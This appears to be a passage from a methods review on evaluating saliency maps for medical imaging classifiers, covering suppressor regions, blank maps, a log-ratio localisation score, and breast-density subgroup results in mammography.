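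Marks outside the target structure can be correct, although Siegel and colleagues treat them all as errors of the method. Suppose a structure's volume is v = g + l, where g depends on head size and l is the remainder the network has to predict. To get l, the network must subtract g, which it can estimate only from the rest of the brain. Other regions then act as suppressors, and a correct map could mark them. However, SmoothGrad assigned little value to those regions on the same networks, so suppressors are unlikely to explain the large marks from LRP.

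The study supports using SmoothGrad to find which structure a network responds to, but gives less support for using it to trace a border. SmoothGrad's maps needed smoothing and a threshold, and they were less sharp for one person's scattered lesions than for a single structure. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad to input×gradient partly because zero in a brain scan means no brain tissue, so zero is a strange reference value.

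### What to report with the map

A report should include how often the method produced a blank map. Kuturin and colleagues found that Grad-CAM on a vision transformer returned an all-zero map for 7 of 200 images. Another method returned zeros for every image because the software supplied no gradients for the attention layers. Leaving blank maps out of an average makes a method look better than it is. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) counts them as misses. It also gives separate results for all findings marked by experts and for those the classifier flagged, which helps to separate the classifier's misses from the map's.

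The reported scores should come from the code that produces the maps users will see. Kuturin and colleagues measured agreement with the edited region for both their benchmark code (0.483) and the code that would serve the maps to users (0.471). The difference was small in this case, but they had to measure both to know that.

For small features, a raw share of the map's value can be misleading. If a lesion covers 1% of the breast and gets 3% of the value, mass accuracy is only 0.03. Jaheen reports a ratio instead:

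log₂(value per pixel in the lesion / value per pixel in the rest of the breast)

For this lesion, the score is log₂(3.06), or about 1.6. A uniform map scores 0 whatever the size of the lesion, and each extra point means the ratio doubles.

An average can also hide the patients for whom a map works worst. In Jaheen's study of 1,345 mammograms with cancer, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell within 5 mm of the lesion in 58% of the images of less dense breasts and 44% of those of dense breasts, where tissue can hide a cancer. Much of the gap came from the type of lesion. Dense breasts more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks, and these scored 1.81 points lower than solid lumps, a ratio 3.5 times smaller. After Jaheen adjusted for such differences, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant once corrected for the number of tests.

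The filling-in test showed that the classifiers also relied less on the lesions in dense breasts. A map that misses a cancer may therefore accurately show that the classifier hardly used it. In 94 to 99% of the images, removing a map's highest-ranked pixels lowered the score more than removing its lowest-ranked ones, even though many of the maps missed the lesion. Jaheen recommends reporting each classifier's results by breast density, before and after adjusting for lesion type, along with a measure of how much the classifier relies on the lesion.
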